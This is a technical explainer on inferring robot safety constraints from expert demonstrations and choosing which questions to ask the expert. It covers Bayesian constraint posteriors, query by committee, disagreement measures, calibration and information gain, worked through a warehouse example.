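# Choosing expert queries by disagreement when learned constraints are ambiguous

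## Why demonstrations leave constraints ambiguous

In constraint inference, a robot learns which states to avoid by watching an expert who avoids them. This spares a designer from writing down every rule in advance, which is hard when the rules depend on circumstances or when people follow them without having put them into words. But the same demonstrations usually fit several different sets of rules. The learner can then pick one without knowing whether it is right, try things out and risk breaking a rule, or ask the expert. Asking takes up the expert's time, and the learner could work out the answers to many possible questions alone. One way to find useful questions is to look for states on which the rule sets that fit the demonstrations disagree. This idea comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person will label.

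### The decision process and its missing part

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy picks an action in each state, and the agent wants the policy that collects the most reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), zero or positive, for taking action a in state s, and a budget ε. Leaving out a term that encourages varied behaviour, the problem that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out is

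maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε,

where the discount factor γ, below 1, makes later steps count for less. A budget above zero gives a soft constraint: the agent may enter costly states now and then, as long as the average stays under the limit. With ε = 0 the constraint is hard, and every state-action pair with a positive cost is off limits. Only hard constraints make a state forbidden outright.

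In constraint inference, the learner knows the rewards and often the transitions, and must recover c from recorded trajectories of an expert who maximised reward within the rules. Knowing the reward is a large assumption, which Liu and colleagues justify by noting that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. An expert may always drive round an aisle because it is slow or because it is off limits, and a learner that knows neither the reward nor the rules cannot tell which.

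*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning a penalty on the reward instead of a constraint can fail when the task changes. Suppose an unsafe route earns 2, a safe route earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe route reproduces that choice. In a similar environment where the unsafe route earns 2.5 and the safe route 0.5, the unsafe route still earns 1 after the penalty and is chosen, whereas a hard constraint would block it in both environments.

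### What a detour reveals

Yue and colleagues argue that when the reward is known, if an action would earn more than the expert's own choice and the expert never takes it, that action must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert would not be optimal.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a probability. They assume an expert who is noisily optimal, so that a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has a probability proportional to e^R(ξ). For a candidate constraint set C that permits all N demonstrations in the data D,

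P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) × the product of e^R(ξ) over the demonstrations,

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over every trajectory that C permits. If C rules out even one demonstration, the probability is zero. The demonstrations fix the product, so C matters only through Z(C). Forbidding a lucrative trajectory that the expert passed up shrinks Z(C) a great deal and makes the observed behaviour much more probable.

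But forbidding anything else that the expert did not do also shrinks Z(C) a little, so the best-scoring constraint set is a useless one that forbids every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

In their experiments, the algorithm missed a real constraint and also inferred false ones. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it found constraints on states, actions and features but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay along the bottom edge to the right, so an agent would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden. A lower threshold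 would have detected more of the obstacle's cells, at the risk of marking more cells wrongly.

### Forbidden, or never useful

As with the missed diagonal move, an expert may leave a state unvisited because it is forbidden or because going there was not worthwhile, and the demonstration looks the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and illustrate it with a grid where three different forbidden regions each explain the expert's path. A blocked central row explains the detour. Whether some cells in the top and bottom rows are also blocked makes no real difference to the expert's behaviour, so the path provides little evidence about them.

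Most methods resolve the ambiguity with a default. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behavior. If an action the expert avoided would have earned no more than the expert's own choice, it adds nothing to that set. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the same search and notes that finding a minimal set exactly is intractable, so methods use greedy approximations. A minimal set treats states as allowed when there is no evidence of a ban, so an agent that later has a reason to enter such a state may do harm. The opposite default, treating everything unfamiliar as forbidden, is safe but can leave the agent unable to do a new task well.

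Newer methods learn more from the same demonstrations, but ambiguity remains. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns a model of the robot's motion from safe demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward than the demonstrations. It treats these as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour, so it has a clear advantage over methods that need real violations. However, it can generate such examples only where breaking the constraint would have increased the reward.

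Even the states a learner identifies may differ slightly from the set its designer had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, a set that is larger than the failures themselves and depends on how the system moves. A heavy truck must start braking farther from a cliff edge than a bicycle does, so a constraint learned from one may not suit the other.

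### How deep into a forbidden region demonstrations can reach

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) show precisely what safe demonstrations can establish with certainty about a robot's constraints. They assume that the cost function (the negative of a reward) and the robot's dynamics are known, and they sample trajectories with a lower cost than the expert's. Each of these must violate the unknown constraint somewhere, but this is weak information because a trajectory passes through many states and only one of them has to be forbidden.

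If the space is divided into G cells, each either forbidden or allowed, there are 2ᴳ possible forbidden sets. When a trajectory of T cells has safe ends and does better on the task objective than the demonstration, at least one cell between the ends must be forbidden. This rules out only the sets that allow every cell in between, which number at most 2^(G−T+2), or one set in 1,024 for a trajectory of 12 cells. If the learner instead changes a single point of a demonstration and the result does better, the new point must be the forbidden one, which can rule out half of all the sets.

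To be certain that a state is forbidden, the learner therefore needs a lower-cost trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe. The forbidden state must then be one step from a safe one. If the robot moves at most Δx per time step, every state that it can learn is forbidden for certain lies within Δx of the forbidden region's boundary. For a robot that moves half a metre per step, a forbidden block ten metres wide stays uncertain everywhere but in its outer half metre. In continuous time, only states on the boundary itself can be known for certain to be forbidden.

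This limit does not apply to safe states. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) points out that every safe state lies on some optimal safe demonstration, so the right demonstration could always reveal that the state is safe. For unsafe states, the shell is an upper limit on what demonstrations can reveal. Chou and colleagues note that when the cost is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration reveals nothing about the states beside it, because no path is shorter than a straight line.

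Assumptions about the shape of the forbidden region greatly reduce the ambiguity. If the learner knows that the region is a box aligned with the axes, then any two states known to be forbidden imply that every state in the box between them is forbidden too. The learner can also use the shape to prove that a state is safe even if no demonstration passed through it. This is impossible with independent grid cells, where nothing learned about one cell guarantees that another is safe. A prior preference, such as one for connected regions, also rules out some candidate constraints. It improved recovery in Chou and colleagues' experiments, but it lacks their guarantee that every cell marked forbidden really is forbidden.

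### Why more demonstrations are only a partial cure

More demonstrations help. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot infers its partner's physical constraints from earlier joint work. With two mobile robot arms, the average mismatch between inferred and true constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. The arms were physically coupled, so each one's movements carried information about the other's limits. We should not expect results this good where the expert has no reason to go near the states in doubt.

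The variety of demonstrations matters more than their number. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), observe that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, there is no clear way to choose between them. They collect demonstrations of several tasks under the same rules, so that different goals take the expert to different states. They also say that the constraint is fully determined if there are as many distinct optimal expert policies as state-action pairs, each limited by the constraint and none a mixture of the others. On the 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, that would be 648 policies. They call this condition strong and think full recovery is the wrong goal, since a learner can be safe without knowing the rules for states it will never have a reason to enter. That seems right, and it affects which questions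 are worth asking the expert.

Experts' demonstrations can also become less informative with practice. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that one recorded movement often fits several kinds of mechanical constraint, such as a sliding joint and a hinge, and that people who know a task well tend to leave out the contacts that would distinguish them. The robot in that paper makes its own exploratory movements to tell the candidates apart. Tugging at a drawer to test it does little harm, but driving into a cell to test whether it is forbidden may cause the accident the constraint exists to prevent, which is a reason to ask an expert instead.

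Reward learning has the same problem. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person's demonstrations may neglect a feature of the task because the person does not care about it or because they were attending to something else. The robot identifies the features that the demonstrations leave ambiguous and asks for new demonstrations that address them. The same reasoning extends easily to constraints.

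### Keeping every explanation that fits

A learner that intends to query an expert should keep multiple candidate constraints instead of settling on one default. A *constraint hypothesis* is one candidate account of which states, actions or side effects are forbidden. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with all the demonstrations and answers so far. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) notes that this set may be infinite when a parameter is continuous, such as the position of a wall. A state counts as certainly safe or certainly unsafe only if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label.

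The *ambiguous region* is the set of states on which hypotheses in a version space V disagree, meaning all x for which V contains h₁ and h₂ with h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). The definition comes from work on classifiers, where *Activized Learning* (2011) calls this set the region of disagreement and credits the basic algorithm to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994. A learner should not ask about states outside the region, because if the truth is in V and all of V agrees on x, the learner can already infer the answer.

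A hypothesis either agrees with the demonstrations or does not, but some hypotheses are usually more plausible than others. A *prior* gives each hypothesis h a probability before any evidence. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a uniform prior, as do Scobee and Sastry. The *posterior* gives each hypothesis's probability after the evidence so far, D, by Bayes' rule: P(h | D) is proportional to P(D | h) × P(h). An answer from the expert updates the posterior by the same rule. If the expert never errs, an answer that contradicts a hypothesis has probability zero under it, so that hypothesis is eliminated and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up to sum to one. If the expert sometimes errs, the contradicted hypothesis only becomes less probable.

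### The warehouse example

Suppose a robot carries goods across a warehouse floor divided into cells, and its reward favours short trips. The expert's runs show that most cells are allowed, but none enters A, B or C, three neighbouring cells in a row. A shorter route was available through A, around B over floor the expert used on other runs, and then through C. The expert took a longer route, so at least one of A and C must be forbidden. The runs give no evidence about whether B is forbidden, because the shorter route avoids it.

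This leaves six of the eight ways to forbid some, all or none of the three cells. If the robot also knows that the forbidden zone is one unbroken stretch of at most two cells, it can rule out {A, C} and {A, B, C}, leaving four hypotheses. The table gives each a posterior probability, chosen for illustration, and shows what happens to it when a reliable expert answers a question about A.

| Forbidden cells | Probability now | After "A is forbidden" | After "A is allowed" |
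|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| {C} | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that forbid each cell gives a 0.7 probability that A is forbidden, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so all three cells are in the ambiguous region. The first two hypotheses forbid A and allow C, while the other two do the reverse, so an answer about A also tells us whether C is forbidden. B remains uncertain, with a 0.43 probability of being forbidden if A is forbidden and 0.67 if A is allowed. A second question, about B, would identify the true hypothesis. Two questions are enough for three cells because of what is already known about the zone's shape.

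Now suppose the expert answers wrongly one time in ten and says A is allowed. The learner multiplies the first two probabilities by 0.1 and the last two by 0.9, then rescales. The four probabilities become about 0.12, 0.09, 0.53 and 0.26. The chance that A is forbidden drops from 0.7 to 0.21, which may still be too high for a robot about to drive through A.

### The query loop

The classifier algorithm in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) starts with every hypothesis in play, asks for a label only where the hypotheses disagree, and drops those that fit the labels clearly worse than the best one. A learner with uncertain constraints can follow much the same loop:

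1. Represent the hypotheses that are still plausible, as a full list with probabilities if there are four of them and as a sample if there are millions.
2. Score the possible queries. A query may concern a state, a trajectory or a feature, or it may request a new demonstration, and the score may measure disagreement, the information expected from the answer, or the effect of the answer on the robot's plan.
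3. Put the best-scoring query to the expert.
4. Update the hypotheses, removing those that the answer contradicts or lowering their probability if the answer might be wrong.
5. Stop if the remaining uncertainty no longer justifies another question, and otherwise return to the second step with the new probabilities.

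## Measuring disagreement among constraint hypotheses

To find disagreement, a learner has to store its constraint hypotheses in a form it can compare. The warehouse has only four hypotheses, so a list is enough. But 30 cells have about a billion possible sets of forbidden cells. If a constraint can apply to any combination of state and action, as Scobee and Sastry allow, a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves has 2⁶⁴⁸ candidate sets, a number with 196 digits. Their algorithm returns only one of these, which a robot can use to plan a route but not to tell which parts of the set are in doubt.

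A learner that queries an expert can instead keep a sample of hypotheses, drawn at random in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.4 makes up about 40% of the sample. The fraction of the sample that forbids a state then estimates the probability that the state is forbidden. Alternatively, the learner can train several constraint models on the same demonstrations and compare their predictions. Either collection serves as a *committee*, and the learner asks the expert about the states on which the committee's members disagree.

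### Sampling from the posterior over constraints

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to draw such a sample. Their method, Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning (BICRL), infers a posterior over constraint sets, whereas earlier work produced a single best estimate. They suggest using the posterior for active learning and for planning that is robust across several hypotheses.

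Liu and colleagues set out the calculation. A hypothesis has two parts: a set C that marks each state as forbidden or allowed, and a penalty for entering a forbidden state. For each hypothesis, the method works out how an expert would behave if it were true. In simplified form, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − penalty (if a leads into C) + expected V(next state),

and the value of a state combines the values of all the actions available there:

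V(s) = log Σₐ e^Q(s, a).

The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is then e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Better actions are more likely, but mistakes remain possible. Multiplying these probabilities over every recorded step gives the likelihood of the demonstrations. The product should also include the environment's transition probabilities, but they are the same under every hypothesis and cancel out when hypotheses are compared.

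Suppose the shortcut at a junction is worth 5, the detour is worth 3, and the expert takes the detour. The probability of this choice is 0.12 if the shortcut is allowed and above 0.999 if it carries a penalty of 10. A single run therefore raises the odds that the shortcut is forbidden about eightfold, and three such runs raise them almost 600-fold.

If the expert took the shortcut once, the hypothesis that forbids it would become much less probable but not impossible. BICRL can therefore learn from imperfect demonstrations, which Papadimitriou and colleagues list among its advantages. With Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, one lapse may lead to a less restrictive constraint set. Because the likelihood is a product over individual steps, BICRL can also use fragments of trajectories, or even single state-action pairs.

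The likelihood scores one hypothesis at a time, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to find good ones among the many. This is a random walk that visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes the steps for a successor to BICRL. In that successor, constraints apply to features of the state, such as being inside a marked region, and each feature has an on-off indicator and a penalty.

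1. Start with random indicators and random penalties.
2. Pick a feature at random, and either flip its indicator or add a little random noise to its penalty.
3. Compute the likelihood of the data under the changed hypothesis.
4. If the likelihood is at least as high as before, keep the change. If it is lower, keep the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
5. Return to the second step, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

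The fourth step sometimes moves the walk to a less likely hypothesis, so the walk produces a sample instead of only climbing to the most likely hypothesis. The learner estimates each state's posterior from how often the state was forbidden along the walk, usually leaving out the early rounds.

Most constraint inference methods are slow because they must compute a new policy for every hypothesis they evaluate. Papadimitriou and Brown avoid this by having a person sort demonstrations into groups from good to very bad. The likelihood then depends only on whether a hypothesis gives the better groups a higher average reward per step. The person can also say how much worse one group is than another, which lets the algorithm learn that some constraints matter more than others, as in their simulated environment with two forbidden regions whose true penalties were 10 and 100. However, the algorithm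 reports only the most probable hypothesis it found. To choose questions, a learner would also have to keep the other hypotheses it visited.

It should also keep whole hypotheses rather than only a probability for each state. In the warehouse, separate probabilities for A and C would not show that exactly one of them is forbidden.

Sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a sampler in the warehouse changes one cell at a time and starts at {A}. It can propose adding B, which it accepts with probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. But it cannot reach {C}, because that takes two changes and the set in between is either the empty set, which the demonstrations rule out, or {A, C}, which the robot's knowledge of the zone's shape rules out. It cannot reach {B, C} for similar reasons. The sampler therefore moves back and forth between {A} and {A, B}, and the learner concludes that A is certainly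 forbidden when the correct probability is 0.7. It then has no reason to ask about A. If the expert model allows for mistakes, the empty set has a small probability and the sampler eventually reaches {C} through it, but this can take a very long time. Running several samplers from different starting points makes the problem easier to notice, and letting the sampler change two cells at once removes it here.

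### Variational models and ensembles

Liu and colleagues report that BICRL had mainly been validated on discrete states, and they call its extension to continuous states an open problem. Papadimitriou and colleagues have a hierarchical version that reduces computation by inferring constraints in separate parts of the domain and then combining them. For large or continuous spaces, though, the usual method is *variational inference*, which searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the true posterior. This replaces sampling with an optimisation problem of the kind that neural networks handle well.

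The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a 2023 method of this type, variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs two positive numbers, α and β. They define a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, for a quantity φ that measures how far the action should be allowed in that state. The cost of the action is 1 − φ. Training maximises

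E[log P(D | φ)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where q is the network's distribution, the first term favours constraints that explain the demonstrations D, and the second term measures how far q has moved from the prior and holds it back.

A Beta distribution over φ gives both an estimate of φ and the uncertainty in that estimate. If the network outputs α = β = 1 for an action, all values of φ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the network has learned nothing about the action's cost. If it outputs α = β = 50, the mean is still 0.5, but φ is almost certainly close to 0.5, so the action very likely has an intermediate cost. The variance of φ is 0.083 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second. A learner with this kind of model should therefore look for actions where φ has a high variance, rather than a mean near 0.5.

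The drawback of this convenience for asking questions is that each pair has its own Beta distribution, so the model does not record which pairs go together. An answer about A would change the prediction for C only indirectly, when the learner retrained the network.

Many methods also discard the spread once they have computed it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier Bayesian work projects the posterior onto a tractable family and then returns the mean constraint as a point estimate. Its own method uses a cautious value instead. If a user asks for 90% confidence, the method takes the value that φ has a 90% chance of exceeding. For a trajectory with a Beta distribution of α = 9 and β = 1, the mean is 0.9 and the cautious value is 0.77. For a flat distribution, the mean is 0.5 and the cautious value is only 0.1. More demonstrations make α and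 β larger and the distribution narrower, so developers can also use the method to decide when they have collected enough. The method handles uncertainty by choosing a cautious estimate, but a learner with access to an expert could query the expert instead.

An ensemble is simpler to build. The learner trains the same constraint network several times, with different random starting weights or different subsets of the demonstrations, and treats each result as one hypothesis. This takes several times as long as training one network. *Dropout* is a faster approximation that uses a single network and switches off a random part of it at each prediction, so that repeated predictions come from slightly different models. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead draws samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions, and uses each sample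 as a hypothesis about the unknown constraint.

When the members of a committee give probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes, a learner has to separate disagreement from shared doubt. One method in the survey by Liu and colleagues does this with dropout and *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for an evenly balanced yes-or-no question and zero for a settled one. The method takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two models both give a trajectory a 50% chance of being allowed, the result is zero, because they agree. If one gives it 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, but the result is one bit. The method uses this quantity to train a better constraint model, but a learner could equally use it to choose which trajectories to show an expert.

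### Query by committee

The idea of choosing questions by a vote comes from research on classifiers. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training an even number of classifiers on the same labelled examples, each drawn at random from the version space. The learner then looks for an input that half of them label positive and half negative, asks a teacher for the label, and retrains the committee with the new example included.

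An even split in a large committee is valuable because it indicates that about half of the version space lies on each side, so either answer will eliminate about half of it. No yes-or-no query can guarantee eliminating more, which is the principle behind generalized binary search. In most learning problems, measuring the two halves directly is impractical, but a computer can estimate their sizes by drawing committee members from the version space and counting their votes.

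Seung and colleagues illustrate this with the game of high-low, in which a player tries to locate a number between 0 and 1 and learns after each guess whether it was too high or too low. Random guesses become less useful as the game goes on, because more of them fall outside the interval that could still contain the number. A guess in the middle of that interval always halves it, and a query chosen by a large committee falls close to the middle.

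Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a version with only two members. Inputs arrive at random, one by one. For each input the learner draws two hypotheses from the version space, and it asks for the label only if the two disagree. If a fraction F of the version space, weighted by probability, gives an input one label and the rest gives it the other, the chance of a query is

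2F(1 − F).

This is 0.5 when the hypotheses are evenly divided on an input, about 0.1 when F is 0.05, and zero when every hypothesis agrees. They prove that if each query yields at least a fixed amount of information on average, the error falls exponentially with the number of queries. For one family of geometric problems, they show that this average is at least 0.672 bits in any number of dimensions.

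The algorithm stops after a long enough run of inputs on which the two hypotheses agree. With n queries asked so far, a tolerated error of ε and a permitted failure rate of δ, the run must be longer than

(1/ε) × ln(π²(n + 1)² / 3δ).

With ten queries and both ε and δ set to 5%, this comes to about 180 inputs in a row. A robot could apply a similar test to states drawn from its normal operation. This would add no work for the expert, because the robot asks only about disputed states. Seung and colleagues acknowledge that disputed inputs become rarer as the learner improves, so finding the next one takes longer. A robot with a few hundred cells can avoid this search by scoring them all.

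Scoring every possible question and asking the one with the highest score can also fail, as Freund and colleagues describe for a problem with two unknown thresholds. For example, a robot might divide its work equally between two long aisles, each blocked from some unknown point onwards. A question about the middle of the uncertain stretch in either aisle halves the version space, so both questions get the top score. If the learner always breaks the tie in favour of the first aisle, it will locate that barrier ever more precisely and learn nothing about the second. A prediction made by drawing a random hypothesis would then be wrong at least one time in six, however many questions the learner asked. The committee filter avoids this because inputs keep arriving from both aisles, and the committee soon stops disagreeing about those from the first.

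Drawing the candidates from real inputs also keeps the questions sensible. Freund and colleagues describe an earlier handwriting experiment in which an algorithm constructed its own images to ask about, and many contained no recognisable character. A robot that searched all mathematically possible states for the greatest disagreement could likewise ask about a pose that it can never reach and that the expert cannot judge.

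These results about classifiers only partly carry over to constraints. "Forbidden" and "allowed" can replace the two labels, and the demonstrations shrink the initial version space. But both papers assume that the teacher never makes a mistake and that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right.

### Vote entropy and posterior variance

With more than two members, the committee gives a finer score than agree or disagree. Let p be the fraction of members that forbid a state, or the posterior probability that it is forbidden if the learner can compute that exactly. *Vote entropy* is the entropy of the split,

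H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is zero for a unanimous committee and one bit for an even split. *Posterior variance* is p(1 − p), the variance of a quantity that equals 1 if the state is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. It ranges from zero to 0.25.

For a yes-or-no label, variance and entropy both rank states by how close p is to 0.5, so they always give the same order. The variance is 0.25 − d², where d is the distance between p and 0.5, so it falls as d grows. The entropy is the same for p and 1 − p, and its slope, log₂((1 − p)/p), is positive below 0.5 and negative above, so it also falls as d grows. The query probability of Freund and colleagues is twice the variance, so it gives the same order too.

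The choice between entropy and variance matters if the learner stops asking when the best score drops below a threshold. At p = 0.01, the entropy is 8% of its maximum, while the variance is 4% of its maximum. The choice can also matter when there are more than two possible answers, such as "forbidden", "allowed" and "allowed at low speed", because the two measures can rank states differently.

Here are the scores for the warehouse:

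| Cell | Probability that it is forbidden | Posterior variance | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

The learner asks about B first. If B is forbidden, {A, B} and {B, C} remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If B is allowed, {A} and {C} remain, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In both cases the two survivors disagree about A, so a question about A settles which hypothesis is true. (A question about C would do equally well.)

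Asking about A first also takes two questions, so with a patient and reliable expert the order makes no difference here. The order matters if the expert has time for only one question. After an answer about B, the most probable remaining hypothesis is the true one 70% of the time, compared with 60% after an answer about A.

The scores in the table are exact because the robot can list all its hypotheses. With a sampled committee, p is only an estimate, and small committees often miss rare hypotheses. If a state has a 5% chance of being forbidden, a committee of ten will unanimously allow it about 60% of the time, and the learner will then treat the state as settled. With 50 members, this happens about 8% of the time. A 5% chance of driving into a forbidden cell may be worth a question, so where violations are serious, the committee should be large enough to include hypotheses with probabilities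 that low.

### Questions that a committee never asks

Disagreement reveals uncertainty only where committee members differ. Members trained in the same way may all make the same mistake, and a larger committee does not help if they do.

This can easily happen in constraint learning, because many methods, as Liu and colleagues note, penalise large constraints. Suppose the warehouse robot trains ten networks with such a penalty. Some networks forbid A to explain the detour and the others forbid C, but all ten allow B, because forbidding it would explain nothing more. The committee's vote entropy for B is therefore zero, although B is the most uncertain cell under the full posterior. Different random starting weights would not change this, because the error comes from the training objective. Training the members with different size penalties might change it, and including some members that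 forbid whatever the expert never visited would.

A more serious failure occurs when the truth is not among the hypotheses. Suppose the warehouse robot assumes that the forbidden zone is unbroken, but in fact A and C are forbidden and B is allowed. The robot asks about B and then A, and the expert correctly answers that B is allowed and A is forbidden. Only the hypothesis {A} fits both answers, so the robot concludes that C is safe and may drive into it. Neither answer contradicts the robot's assumptions, and no disagreement remains among its hypotheses.

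Even a direct answer about C might not help. If the robot assumes that the expert is always right, "C is forbidden" eliminates its last hypothesis, which at least shows that something is wrong. But if the robot allows for mistaken answers, {A} is the only hypothesis left and keeps a probability of one whatever the expert says, so the robot would attribute the answer to human error. A learner therefore needs to watch for answers that were improbable under all its hypotheses. It will see such answers only if it occasionally asks about states on which the committee agrees, even though those questions score lowest on any measure of disagreement.

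The other remedy is to widen the hypothesis class. Without the assumption about shape, {A, C} would remain a possibility for the warehouse robot, which would need at most three questions instead of two. One extra question matters little with three cells, but with thousands of cells the number of questions could become unmanageable. Even a very large class will also leave out some constraints. Scobee and Sastry consider every possible set of state-action pairs, but if the state does not record what the robot is carrying, no such set can express a rule that bars only robots with fragile loads from a cell.

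### Overconfident posteriors

A learner may have the right hypotheses and still give them the wrong probabilities. A posterior is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the states that it rates as 70% likely to be forbidden should be forbidden. An overconfident posterior puts its probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so uncertain states look settled.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration for learned rewards. It compared three methods on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, each with five short demonstrations: a Markov chain sampler used as the reference, an older variational method called AVRIL, and the paper's own variational method, QVIRL. For each cell, each method gave a range that should contain the true reward with a probability of 90%. The range contained the true reward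 in 89% of cells for the sampler, 90% for QVIRL, and only 52% for AVRIL.

AVRIL's ranges are too narrow because it gives each reward a distribution but keeps only a single estimate of each action's long-run value. Its rewards must be consistent with that estimate, and so with one policy, even when the demonstrations fit several. QVIRL instead puts the distribution on the long-run values, including how they vary together, and derives the rewards from them. AVRIL was also very sensitive to a setting that controls how tightly it ties rewards to values. When the setting was too low, the posterior reverted to the prior, and when it was too high, the posterior collapsed to almost a single point. The 52% figure comes from the best setting that Bajgar and colleagues found on separate test grids, and this tuning gave AVRIL an advantage.

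The overconfidence mattered when the learner chose its own queries. Bajgar and colleagues let each method request up to 30 further five-step demonstrations, choosing the starting state expected to give the most information about the reward. QVIRL performed nearly as well as the sampler. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about ten queries.

AVRIL's failure suggests that a poor approximation can be wrong about which states are uncertain, as well as how uncertain they are. Overconfidence alone need not change which state the learner asks about. If a method exaggerates every probability in the same way, turning 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.8, the state closest to 0.5 is still the same one, and the main harm is that the learner stops asking too soon.

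This experiment concerned rewards, and its calibration test did not include an ensemble. Variational constraint models may not be overconfident to the same degree, but a constraint model that learns alongside a single policy could plausibly have AVRIL's weakness. Before relying on such a model to choose queries, developers can generate simulated worlds with known forbidden states, produce demonstrations in them, and group the states by the model's estimated probability that each is forbidden. If far more than 5% of the states in the "5% likely to be forbidden" group are forbidden, the learner will skip necessary queries.

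## Choosing queries by expected information gain

Disagreement among hypotheses shows what a learner is unsure about, but not how much an answer would help. If the expert is often wrong about a cell, asking about it may help little, even when the hypotheses are evenly divided. *Expected information gain* measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, on average. It comes from experimental design, the study of which measurements to make. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most common objective in Bayesian experimental design and typically the best-performing.

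### From entropy to information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain the learner is about which hypothesis is true:

H(h) = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h).

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain and 2 bits when four are equally likely. The warehouse hypotheses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so their entropy is 1.846 bits.

Suppose the robot asks about B and the expert never errs. The answer "forbidden" has a probability of 0.5 and leaves {A, B} and {B, C} with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an entropy of 0.971 bits. The answer "allowed" leaves {A} and {C} with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an entropy of 0.722 bits. The average is 0.846 bits, so the question removes 1 bit. For any query with an answer y, the expected information gain is

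gain = H(h) − E[H(h | y)],

where the second term averages the remaining entropy over the possible answers.

This form is slow to compute, because the learner must work out a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible query. A robot choosing among 300 cells would need 600 of them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this for classifiers by swapping the roles of hypothesis and answer. The joint entropy of the two can be split in either order:

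H(h, y) = H(h) + E[H(y | h)] = H(y) + E[H(h | y)].

Moving one term across on each side gives

gain = H(y) − E[H(y | h)].

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew which hypothesis was true, so it measures the randomness of the answer itself. Both terms can be computed from the current posterior alone. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because a query scores highly when each hypothesis gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

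If the expert never errs, each hypothesis determines the answer, so the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. For a question about a single state, this entropy equals vote entropy, so the two methods rank the questions identically.

### When the expert can be wrong

If the expert instead answers wrongly one time in ten, even a robot that knew the true hypothesis would have 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The two answers about B are still equally likely, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. For A, the expert says "forbidden" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which gives an entropy of 0.925 bits and a gain of 0.925 − 0.469 = 0.456 bits.

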